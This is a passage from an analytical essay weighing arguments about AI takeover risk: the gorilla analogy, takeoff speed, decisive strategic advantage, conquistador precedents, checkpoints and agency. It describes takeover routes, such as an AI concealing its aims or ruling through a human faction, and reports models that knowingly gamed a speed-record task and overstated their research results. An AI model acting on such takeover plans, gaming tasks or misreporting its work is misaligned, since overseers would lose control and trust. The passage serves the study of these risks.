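Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe even important technologies such as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they think this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

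They also reject the familiar picture that places animals, humans and future machines along one line of increasing intelligence. They argue that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone a way to measure it on a single scale. In their view, AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. They consider AI another tool, and argue that humans owe their power more to mastering tools than to biology.

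A tool adds to its owner's power only while the owner can direct it, and Russell was asking whether people could direct machines more capable than themselves. The move from intelligence to power does not answer that question, so Narayanan and Kapoor need further reasons to think people would stay in charge. One is that in many areas machines may not be able to get far ahead of people. Their example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where much of the error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. If the best possible forecaster would be right 80 per cent of the time and a trained human team is right 78 per cent of the time, a machine could beat the team by at most two percentage points, however intelligent it became.

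*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to advance very quickly, replies with a joke from a 2017 paper by Garfinkel and others. That paper uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a human. Likewise, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. The group also sees no reason why the limit of forecasting ability should lie at the human level. An observer in 1980 would have put that limit at the level of professional pundits, and one in 2010 at the level of the best individual forecasters, but teams have since done better than both.

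Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 in a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that they had never claimed human performance was fixed. They argued that people forecast better with better data, training and tools, including AI, so progress in AI improves human performance as well as AI performance. That is a fair correction, but if a person working with an AI system matches the best AI system working alone, the pair may do well because the AI contributes nearly everything. Their success would then be poor evidence that the person could notice the AI's mistakes.

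### What has changed since 2025

The September guide also concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in the second step of the classic case. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect such a loop to produce superintelligence, because many of the limits on AI systems come from regulation, organisations and the need for real-world experiments, which a system can't remove by improving its own design. AI Futures Project expects that AI could remove some of these limits, for instance by helping to persuade officials to cut red tape.

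By May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson thought the economic half of Kapoor and Narayanan's view fitted much of the evidence. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment was still rising among radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He was much less convinced by their view of the dangers. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that they had made two separate arguments. They expect slow effects on jobs because companies take time to build products and reorganise work. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A power-seeking AI system would not need to go through it either. So the slow economic effects, the best-supported part of their view, are weak evidence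 against either argument for existential risk. The essay *ai is not normal technology* makes the related objection that AI's effects could be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

Kapoor and Narayanan have also slightly revised their description of current systems. When Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about $916, they and three colleagues criticised the announcement, noting, for example, that the "single prompt" behind the project ran to thousands of lines and that Google had not released the code. But they accepted that the project added to mounting evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. It is harder to think of such systems as tools like a hammer, though working alone for days on an assigned task is different from having aims of one's own.

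In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. This exception comes from the classic case, so someone could agree with him that AI is nothing like a species and still worry about an intelligence explosion.

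### Testing the comparison with animals

Some objections to the analogy don't depend on the view that AI is normal. One is that the more intelligent of two species does not generally dominate the other, as AI Impacts' page illustrates with elephants and moths. The best reply is to weaken the premise to the claim that a large enough lead in certain abilities can bring control, which is all the argument needs. Humans are the example, since people usually get the land when they and gorillas both want it. But the premise then rests on a single case, which can't show how large the lead has to be.

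It is also not obvious which abilities count. A calculator does sums better than any human, but this gives it no control over people. Ngo's wording deals with this fairly well, because he says that AI systems will become more capable than people "at the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". Those tasks presumably include planning, persuasion, scientific research and fighting wars. This version is much easier to test, because one can check how well AI does each of them. It also doesn't need the comparison with gorillas, since its premise is about what keeps humans in control, not what raised them above other apes.

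A deeper objection is that human dominance may have little to do with individual minds. A person alone in a forest without tools or language would be no threat to gorillas. People became a threat because they could store knowledge and pass it on, and European conquerors did not need better brains than the people they conquered. Jaegle and a co-author (2022) generalise the point. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, such as other agents, language and technology. An agent that does well in one context will generally do less well in another. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) also objects to comparing AI with the intelligence of an individual.

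AI systems, however, already have much of this context. They learn from human writing and use human software, and developers can give whatever one copy learns to all the others. If people owe their position to shared knowledge and cooperation, machines that share knowledge faster would have the same advantage. The objection therefore changes the explanation of human dominance but does little to reduce the risk from AI. It is stronger where culture means laws, property and public offices, because an AI system doesn't gain legal authority by learning about these institutions.

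The objection about culture also counts against parts of the classic case. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a single system uses its superior intelligence to build molecular factories with very little help. If power depends heavily on context, the system would have to spend longer acquiring allies, equipment and practical knowledge, and people would have more chances to notice.

### Gorillas did not design humans

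The most natural objection is that gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people decide which AI systems to build, train and delete. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Maarten Boudry develop this point in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the argument that natural selection will favour selfish AI. They compare AI development to domestication. Breeders choose gentle dogs over ones that bite, and companies have similar reasons to keep the models that customers find helpful. But they accept that superintelligent systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing as wild organisms do.

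A group of biologists and AI scholars has since challenged their view, warning about "Evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. Boudry defends the original view in *What Does AI Want?* and answers the title's question with "nothing much".

Being able to design AI is a real advantage for humans, and the three-step comparison with gorillas leaves it out. Carlsmith's version of the analogy, which AI Impacts quotes, allows for it: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." How much design helps depends on whether designers get what they intend, and the designers of the system that kept collecting shields where there were no monsters did not. Domestication has a further weakness as a model, because breeders were always far more intelligent than their animals. The developers of advanced AI might be less capable than the systems they are shaping, and could select only for behaviour they were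 able to check.

Hanson draws a different conclusion from the fact that people make AI. In a 2024 piece for *Reason*, he argues that future AI systems will be humanity's descendants rather than its rivals, because they will inherit many of our "genes", though not our DNA. He compares them to future humans who settle in space. Those people may one day be more powerful than the humans on Earth and have different values, but he thinks it would make little sense to prevent or enslave them now. Hanson accepts much of what the second species argument predicts but denies that it would be bad.

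That reply is more persuasive against the bare comparison with gorillas than against the classic case. The comparison includes no account of what the successors would value, so readers can imagine them as worthy heirs. The classic case includes the claim that human values are intricate, which is a reason for pessimism about what the successors would value. Few people would regard a system as a worthy heir if it filled space with something they found worthless, such as giant cheesecakes.

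### Whether evolution was a contest

Max Daniel, who took part in Garfinkel's forum discussion, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, have disagreed about whether evolution was a competition in intelligence between species. There are good reasons to doubt that it was. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants, and for grass, beetles and bacteria that has not meant larger brains. If the ancestors of gorillas were never under much pressure to out-think the ancestors of humans, the human lead shows what happens when one lineage evolves towards greater intelligence and the others do not. AI companies are all trying to build more intelligent systems, so the second-best system may be close behind the best.

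On the other hand, species do compete for food and territory, and intelligence can decide the result even if nothing in the process aims at it. Neanderthals are a better example than gorillas because they lived much as early modern humans did, used tools and fire, and disappeared after modern humans spread into their territory. However, it is uncertain how much intelligence explains their disappearance.

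Whether humans and gorillas ever competed matters little for the gorilla problem, because gorillas are at the mercy of humans either way. It matters more for the classic case, because some of its defenders use human evolution as evidence that one competitor can pull far ahead of all the others. If humans were not competing with other species, their lead is poor evidence for that claim.

Critics of the analogy also point out that unequal species often get along. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they keep them because bees pollinate crops. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves, in turn, find rodents more easily near the monkeys. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. These critics argue that greater ability makes it easier for a species to cooperate with others or avoid them,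 as well as to destroy them, so a gap in ability is not by itself a reason to expect destruction.

This is a good objection to anyone who infers extinction from a difference in intelligence alone. But bees are safe because they do a job that people can't cheaply do another way. Working horses were useful too, and their numbers collapsed once tractors and lorries could replace them. An AI that could do everything people do would not need humans in this way. Indifference can also be dangerous, since clearing a rainforest kills animals even when no one wishes them harm. And a species can benefit from a relationship it does not control. A well-fed house cat is not in danger, but it has no say in where it lives or whether it breeds. A similar future for humans would avoid extinction but still be an existential catastrophe.

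### What is left if the analogy fails

None of the steps in the classic case mentions animals, so they can hold even if the analogy fails. At least one AI researcher has judged the two kinds of argument separately, in *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a reply to AI Impacts' list. The researcher calls the entry on competent non-aligned agents the core argument and agrees with it completely in principle, but thinks it unlikely to come true in the foreseeable future. The researcher finds the second species argument "very vibe-based", because natural selection gave humans incentives to dominate that the AI systems we create won't necessarily have.

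Two arguments are distinct if one can fail while the other holds. But the researcher rejects the three-step comparison. Ngo's version adds premises about agency and misaligned goals, so it no longer depends on the analogy and, like the classic case, survives the objections about elephants and culture. So the failure of the analogy separates the classic case from the three-step comparison much more clearly than from Ngo's version.

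Some of the critics' other claims would weaken both arguments if true. If Boudry is right that AI systems want nothing much, neither Ngo's argument nor the classic case gives reason to expect a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor's most important claim about safety is that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this isn't particularly hard. They suggest measures such as auditing systems before use and monitoring them afterwards. Email providers, for example, stop fraud mainly by scanning messages, not by restricting what people can write. If such methods kept working on systems far more capable than people, misaligned goals would do limited harm however fast the takeoff.

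AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to the human level, but doubts that it would hold for long afterwards. Its writers compare ordinary computer security with espionage. A good password stops most criminals but not a determined intelligence service, and even spy agencies with strict security rules have to worry about the loyalty of their own staff. The comparison fits only if AI systems become both hostile and very capable, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. This part of the dispute is about machines and safeguards, so evidence about animals will not settle it.

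Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements later resolved the question. By contrast, they think more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty about nuclear war. AI Futures Project replies that the two kinds of risk are not so different, since forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that a risk can deserve preparation before anyone has established that it is real. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to both Ngo's argument and the classic case, because both depend on misalignment.

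These criticisms apply less to gradual disempowerment, because even a tool that its owners control completely could replace workers, officials and soldiers. But Narayanan and Kapoor's slow timetable would give governments longer to respond.

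## Whether gradual progress removes the danger of a takeover

A slow takeoff helps only if people can use the extra time. Whether they can depends on three things that writers often group together as "speed": how long the takeoff lasts, whether it includes a discontinuity, and how wide the gap is between the leading system or developer and the next best. A takeoff could last five years and follow a smooth curve, yet leave one company far ahead of everyone else. The classic case depends on a wide gap, so slow or smooth progress weakens it only by keeping the gap small or giving people time to correct mistakes.

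### How slow a slow takeoff would be

AI Impacts gives two definitions of takeoff speed. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles.

A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and a one-year doubling means 100 per cent. World output now grows by roughly 3 per cent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. So even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval. He expects it to take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate, rather than the decades that some people imagine when they hear "slow takeoff".

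Economic growth can also be a misleading guide to technical progress, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI accounts for 0.01 per cent of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 3 per cent in the first year, 4 in the second, 11 in the third and 78 in the fourth. In the fifth it multiplies by more than five. AI has grown at the same rate throughout, but anyone watching only total output would see almost no change in growth for two years and then a rapid acceleration.

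Smooth progress can still be dangerously fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski. The article discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human work to all of it.

### What a lead is worth

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that a single AI project would become able to take over the world.

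Kokotajlo begins with the history of war. Steamships with iron hulls made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and further advances soon made those steamships obsolete too. He thinks that at several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. No country conquered the world this way because its rivals were never thirty years behind. But if progress becomes much faster, a lead equal to thirty years of past progress would take much less time to build up.

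At ten times the old rate of progress, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate, and at a hundred times, it equals fifty. Kokotajlo's essay gives 15 to 150 years, which is three times what his own assumptions imply. If domination requires a lead equal to thirty years of progress at the old rate, six months is enough only when progress is at least sixty times the old rate. At ten times, the leader would need to be three years ahead.

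Kokotajlo thought a project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret. It would not have to invent more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published ideas as well as its own. Spies might steal some of the secrets, but the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, though secrets are harder to keep across a whole economy than within one company.

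Rivals might respond by forming a coalition and sharing their research with one another but not with the leader. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work as well as a trade embargo, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also noted that a successful coalition would itself be able to dominate everyone else.

In 2021 he withdrew a central step of the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If research produces 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 secret ones, a rival needs three years to catch up. If shared discoveries then make everyone's research ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months. Everyone does as much research in that time as they would have done in three years at the old pace, so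 the acceleration adds nothing to the leader's advantage.

Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Progress that everyone shares is like a strong wind pushing both cars: the distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks. A leader can keep its lead in time only if its acceleration comes mostly from its own discoveries, or if some other advantage compensates for the shared progress.

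The correction removes the main reason for thinking that faster progress favours the leader, but a decisive lead remains possible. Kokotajlo still thinks a company would probably gain such a lead if it did 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed, to Kokotajlo's surprise, that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company, already controlled by AI systems it built or bought, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than fighting it.

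### The conquistadors

A lead of less than thirty years of progress might also be enough. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues this from three early sixteenth-century conquests. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire in Mexico. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Inca city of Cuzco fell the next year. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, although the states he fought had much the same technology.

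The invaders were few and received little help from home. They had some better weapons, but their opponents still killed some of them. Kokotajlo thinks they also had more practice at conquest. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been building forts and seizing ports around Africa for about a century. By analogy, an AI system might not need molecular factories to take over. It might advise one human faction against another and become the real ruler of the winning side.

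The make-up of Cortés's army makes the first example less clear. When he attacked the Aztec capital in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spanish were at most a little over 1 per cent of his army. This supports Kokotajlo's point about diplomacy, especially as the Spanish later betrayed those allies. But it would be misleading to call the event a victory by a tiny force, because the Aztecs lost to a very large army of their neighbours, who had grievances of their own.

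Disease is another complication. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook, lists it as a cause along with the invaders' boldness, their guns and horses, and divisions within both empires. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help Afonso. That is true, but Afonso conquered the least of the invaders, taking ports rather than empires, and Portugal's ships gave it an advantage at sea.

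Citing only successful conquests could also mislead. Japan faced Western fleets in the 1850s that it could not match, but it modernised its economy and army and kept its independence. It had time to study the Western powers and copy what made them strong. If gradual progress gives people that kind of time, Japan may be a better precedent than Mexico. Still, the conquests make it plausible that a modest advantage can be enough to defeat opponents who are divided and taken by surprise.

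### Early failures

Garfinkel thinks gradual progress would leave people less surprised. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, he drew a comparison with climate change, saying that people are not dealing with it adequately but are much better off knowing roughly how the climate will change than waking up one day to find it completely different. He also expects small failures before disastrous ones, and an example of a small failure is the robot gripper that only appeared to hold an object.

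*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a more recent example, a 2026 experiment in which AI models tried to beat the human speed record for training a program to recognise a standard set of small images. Two earlier models could not beat the record of 1.98 seconds, but Anthropic's Claude Fable reached 1.828 seconds with a new technique. It also satisfied the letter of the task while missing its purpose, sometimes knowingly, which is called "specification gaming". People had to regrade its work to separate the real improvement from the rest.

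Garfinkel would expect researchers to catch this kind of fault while it is still harmless, and they did. But researchers had already seen similar faults in much weaker systems, such as the one that circled for points in a boat race, and the problem persisted as models became more capable. The regrading also required people who could understand Fable's solution. Early failures do not fix the problem by themselves, and they are useful as warnings only while someone can still recognise them.

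### Checkpoints for intervention

Some critics of AI risk make a stronger claim, that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI before it can do lasting harm. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after events had passed several distinct checkpoints.
2. These include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
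3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Some people who expect gradual progress conclude that humanity can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way. Steven Pinker says that anyone worried about an all-powerful malevolent computer should simply not build one. Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

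Swoboda and colleagues accept that human decisions matter, but they doubt that checkpoints would work after someone has built a superintelligence. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money in financial markets, sway public opinion with convincing fakes, and get resources without anyone deciding to hand them over. On their analysis, the decision whether to build the system is the only checkpoint that clearly comes before it exists.

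That order of events is close to the classic case. If progress is gradual, people might automate most of the economy or put AI in charge of weapons years before anyone builds a superintelligence. Those checkpoints would then come while people still had an opportunity to refuse, which makes the argument stronger than Swoboda and colleagues allow. But the argument also assumes that people could use that opportunity, and the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be present at every checkpoint.

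*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that developers could more easily agree to stop or slow down while only a handful of companies are at the frontier. If more companies join them later, an earlier takeoff might be slower and safer than a later one. But the leaders would still have to agree, and a small group of close competitors may find it just as hard to slow down as a large group would.

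### Thorstad's doubts about explosive growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that intelligence would grow fast enough to produce a sudden rise. Even exponential growth may be too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years. By contrast, in one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

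Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such extraordinary growth needs extraordinary evidence. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.
- Good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on them.
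- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes only ten times faster.
- Growth runs into physical limits, such as heat, energy and the size of atoms.
- Exponential increases in computing power have tended to produce only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess ratings.

Thorstad also finds the positive arguments weak. To support the idea that more intelligent designers make proportionately better machines, the philosopher David Chalmers compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who would have invented nothing like it. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom suggests several ways AI could improve quickly, such as reading the whole Library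 of Congress. Thorstad considers some of them plausible but sees no reason to think they would sustain growth for long enough.

The last of the five reasons depends on the choice of scale. In chess's Elo system, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about ten times for each loss, and one with an 800-point advantage wins about a hundred times. As a player's rating rises linearly, their odds against a fixed opponent therefore improve exponentially. If control depends on winning contests, linear progress on such a scale could be enough for a takeover.

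Thorstad's other reasons make a classic intelligence explosion less likely, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that AI could gain a smaller lead over humans. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and says diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His bottleneck example also limits acceleration to tenfold, which is enough for the lower end of Kokotajlo's soft takeoff.

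### Leads and jumps in 2026

Recent evidence on the gap between developers mostly counts against one developer pulling far ahead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. Eight days after Fable's release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched its score.

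Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, so even an unusually large advance gave Anthropic only a brief lead among public models. Models that anyone can download were further behind, by six to seven months on cybersecurity. Both gaps are far short of the three-year lead that Kokotajlo's argument needs at ten times the old pace. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it can't measure a lead that a company keeps secret, and Kokotajlo expects a decisive lead to develop in secret.

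Two models can also score close together on a general index but differ widely on particular work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was only five points behind Fable on Epoch AI's general index.

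Steady improvement could produce the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months, even though it looks like a jump. Suppose a project has ten independent parts and fails if any of them is bad. An agent that gets each part right 69 per cent of the time completes about 2.5 per cent of projects. If its success on each part rises to 91.5 per cent, it completes about 41 per cent. Employers would see an abrupt change even though the underlying skill improved much less sharply. This supports those who expect continuous progress, but it also means that such progress may not give much warning.

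Other measures of useful work show smaller gaps between models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's economic effects seem to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

### AI's part in AI research

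The classic case depends most on whether AI can improve AI. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes one such task at OpenAI, where a model carried out a late stage of a smaller model's training from a fairly vague request.

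If AI did the 26 per cent of the work in Anthropic's figure instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, research would be only about 35 per cent faster, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. At 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. So AI's share could rise steadily for a long time with modest effects, and most of the acceleration would come near the end. The increase since February is a reason to take that possibility seriously, although the present share is too small to cause an explosion by itself.

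The work AI cannot yet do may be the most important. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In the human-made technique, a model uses its earlier mistakes to train itself. The models' best attempt achieved 15 per cent of that technique's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' reports also overstated their success. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the technique.

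This is evidence against an explosion being under way, and it fits Thorstad's view that some part of research will hold back the rest. It is only one technique, however, and the image-recognition record shows that a model can find a real improvement when the goal is easy to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) similarly treated the company's models as highly capable in cybersecurity and biology but not in AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that full self-improvement, in which AI designs its successor without human help, had not happened but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

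### A takeoff in a world already full of AI

AI is already in wide use, often in teams of agents, and this has ruled out the "brain in a box". But the seven steps of the classic case do not require a world without earlier AI. A widely used model could still begin to improve itself, hide its aims and overtake its competitors.

By Christiano's measure, such a takeoff could even count as fast. World output has not doubled in any recent four-year period. If a superintelligence appeared within the next year or two and output then doubled within a year, the four-year doubling would not have happened first, however many people had been using chatbots. So far, AI has become widely used but has done much less to transform the economy.

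If AI were already in widespread use, defenders would have capable AI of their own and years of experience with its faults, but a hostile system would have more computers to take over and more organisations that could not easily switch it off. The outcome might not depend on a single leader. In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo wrote that the scenario he found most plausible had become a version of Christiano's sudden loss of control, in which powerful AI systems already in use turn against people together.

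That scenario does not fit the classic picture, because no system has to be far ahead of the others. If one system instead pulled ahead over the same years and took control alone, the result would be close to the classic case. Both scenarios could take the same number of years, so speed does not distinguish them.

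## How much agency each argument needs

Agency might separate the two arguments even if speed does not. The classic case involves a system that keeps one aim for a long time, conceals it, and acts against people once it can win. Ngo's version of the second species argument also requires agents with large-scale goals. The three-step comparison with gorillas has no premise about goals, and gradual disempowerment could happen through AI systems that just do their jobs. But people use "agent" for anything from a chess program to a system that tries to rule the world, so the contrast depends on how much agency each argument needs.

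### Degrees of agency

Garfinkel suggests three criteria: how well goals explain a system's behaviour, how distant in time those goals are, and how far they reach beyond the system's own domain. A chess program does well on the first, since assuming that it is trying to win is a good way to predict its moves. But its goal lasts for one game and concerns only the board. Applied to a few kinds of system, the criteria give a rough scale:

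| System | Do goals explain its behaviour? | How far ahead do they reach? | What do they cover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the next word | Hardly | No distance | Nothing outside the text |
| Agent that fixes a software fault and stops | Fairly well | Minutes to days | The task |
| Agent that runs a business for its owner | Well | Years | The business |
| Agent with large aims of its own | Well | Decades or more | Almost anything |

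Ngo treats agency as several spectra instead of one. They include how well a system understands that it is part of the world, how widely it searches for plans, whether it judges plans by their outcomes, how large and distant those outcomes are, how consistently it sticks to a plan, and how flexibly it adapts. A system can be high on one spectrum and low on another. For example, a navigation app compares a huge number of routes and picks one by its outcome, but its choice doesn't depend on anything that happens after the journey.

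Ngo's argument needs systems that are high on the spectrum of scale, because its second premise, as *AGI safety from first principles* restates it, is about "long-term, large-scale goals". The classic case needs systems that are high on nearly every spectrum of agency. To conceal its aims until it can win, a system has to understand its own situation, plan far ahead and keep to the plan through every test and conversation, since one lapse could expose it. A large population of systems that each took slightly more influence than people meant to give them could succeed with less consistency, because a lapse would expose only one of them. Evidence that AI systems are erratic therefore weakens the classic case more than it weakens Ngo's argument.

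### What utility theory leaves open

Some defenders of the classic case have argued that very capable systems will become strong agents whatever their makers intend. Their argument, called a coherence argument, uses expected utility theory, in which a utility function gives every outcome a number and a rational agent chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. An agent whose preferences fit no such function can make choices that leave it worse off. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples will pay a penny for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original fruit and three pennies less. A clever system would notice losses like this and change itself until its preferences were consistent.

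In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) agrees that a true utility maximiser would be alarming, because many utility functions would give it reason to control everything it could.

The difficulty is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let *h* be a complete history of what a system does and what happens to it, and define:

*U*(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one the system would in fact take, and 0 otherwise.

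The system always scores 1, the highest possible score. The same construction works for a robot that twitches forever, and even for the fruit trader, who maximises a function that gives the highest score to trading in circles. So saying that a system maximises a utility function rules out no behaviour. To predict danger, one has to add that the function concerns the state of the world, such as the number of paperclips in it, and gives weight to the distant future. But adding this assumes the strong agency that the argument was meant to establish.

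A more modest version is only that inconsistent systems face some pressure to become consistent. Grace accepts this but points out that the pressure is finite and that nobody has measured how quickly it would work. It might not even make a system more consistent. Her example is a system that prefers apples to bananas, treats bananas and oranges as equal, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes ranks oranges above pears and sometimes below, so it decides to treat the two as equal, but its preferences are still circular.

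Defenders can reply that a system able to rewrite itself would keep making changes quickly after one failed repair, until it could find nothing more to fix. If so, the intelligence explosion in the classic case both makes the system powerful and turns a loose collection of habits into a single-minded agent. The system might still settle on consistent preferences about its own conduct rather than about the world. Without an explosion, companies build each new generation and can influence how much agency it has, so Ngo's second premise needs other support.

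### Training and demand

Ngo looks for that support in how developers train AI. *AGI safety from first principles* gives two reasons to expect agents: many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour, and the resulting goals will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. For example, a system trained on thousands of tasks that all go better with more computing time could learn to seek computing time even when it has no task that needs it.

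Economic demand is another reason. Grace notes that without an agent, a person has to look at the objective, decide what needs doing and ask the machine for each piece of work. An agent makes those decisions too.

Grace doubts that demand would push developers all the way to the dangerous end of the scale. She calls anything that pushes towards a goal without being a true utility maximiser a "pseudo-agent". Every real system is one, humans included, because exact maximisation takes too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to something close to a utility maximiser, such as a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research and building a mining empire. Systems in between can reliably tidy a house or run a social media account through a huge number of fixed responses, with no tendency to look for strange new methods. Grace thinks customers may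 prefer something in the middle, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw.

Suppose a bold agent would earn a company 100 units and do 60 units of damage, of which the company pays for 20. A cautious agent would earn 70 and do 6 units of damage, of which the company pays for 2. The company makes 80 from the bold agent and 68 from the cautious one, so it chooses the bold one. Society as a whole gains 40 from the bold agent and 64 from the cautious one. If the company had to pay for all the damage, it would choose the cautious agent. Grace accepts that the market would probably produce more agency than is good for society, though she sees no reason to expect an extreme amount.

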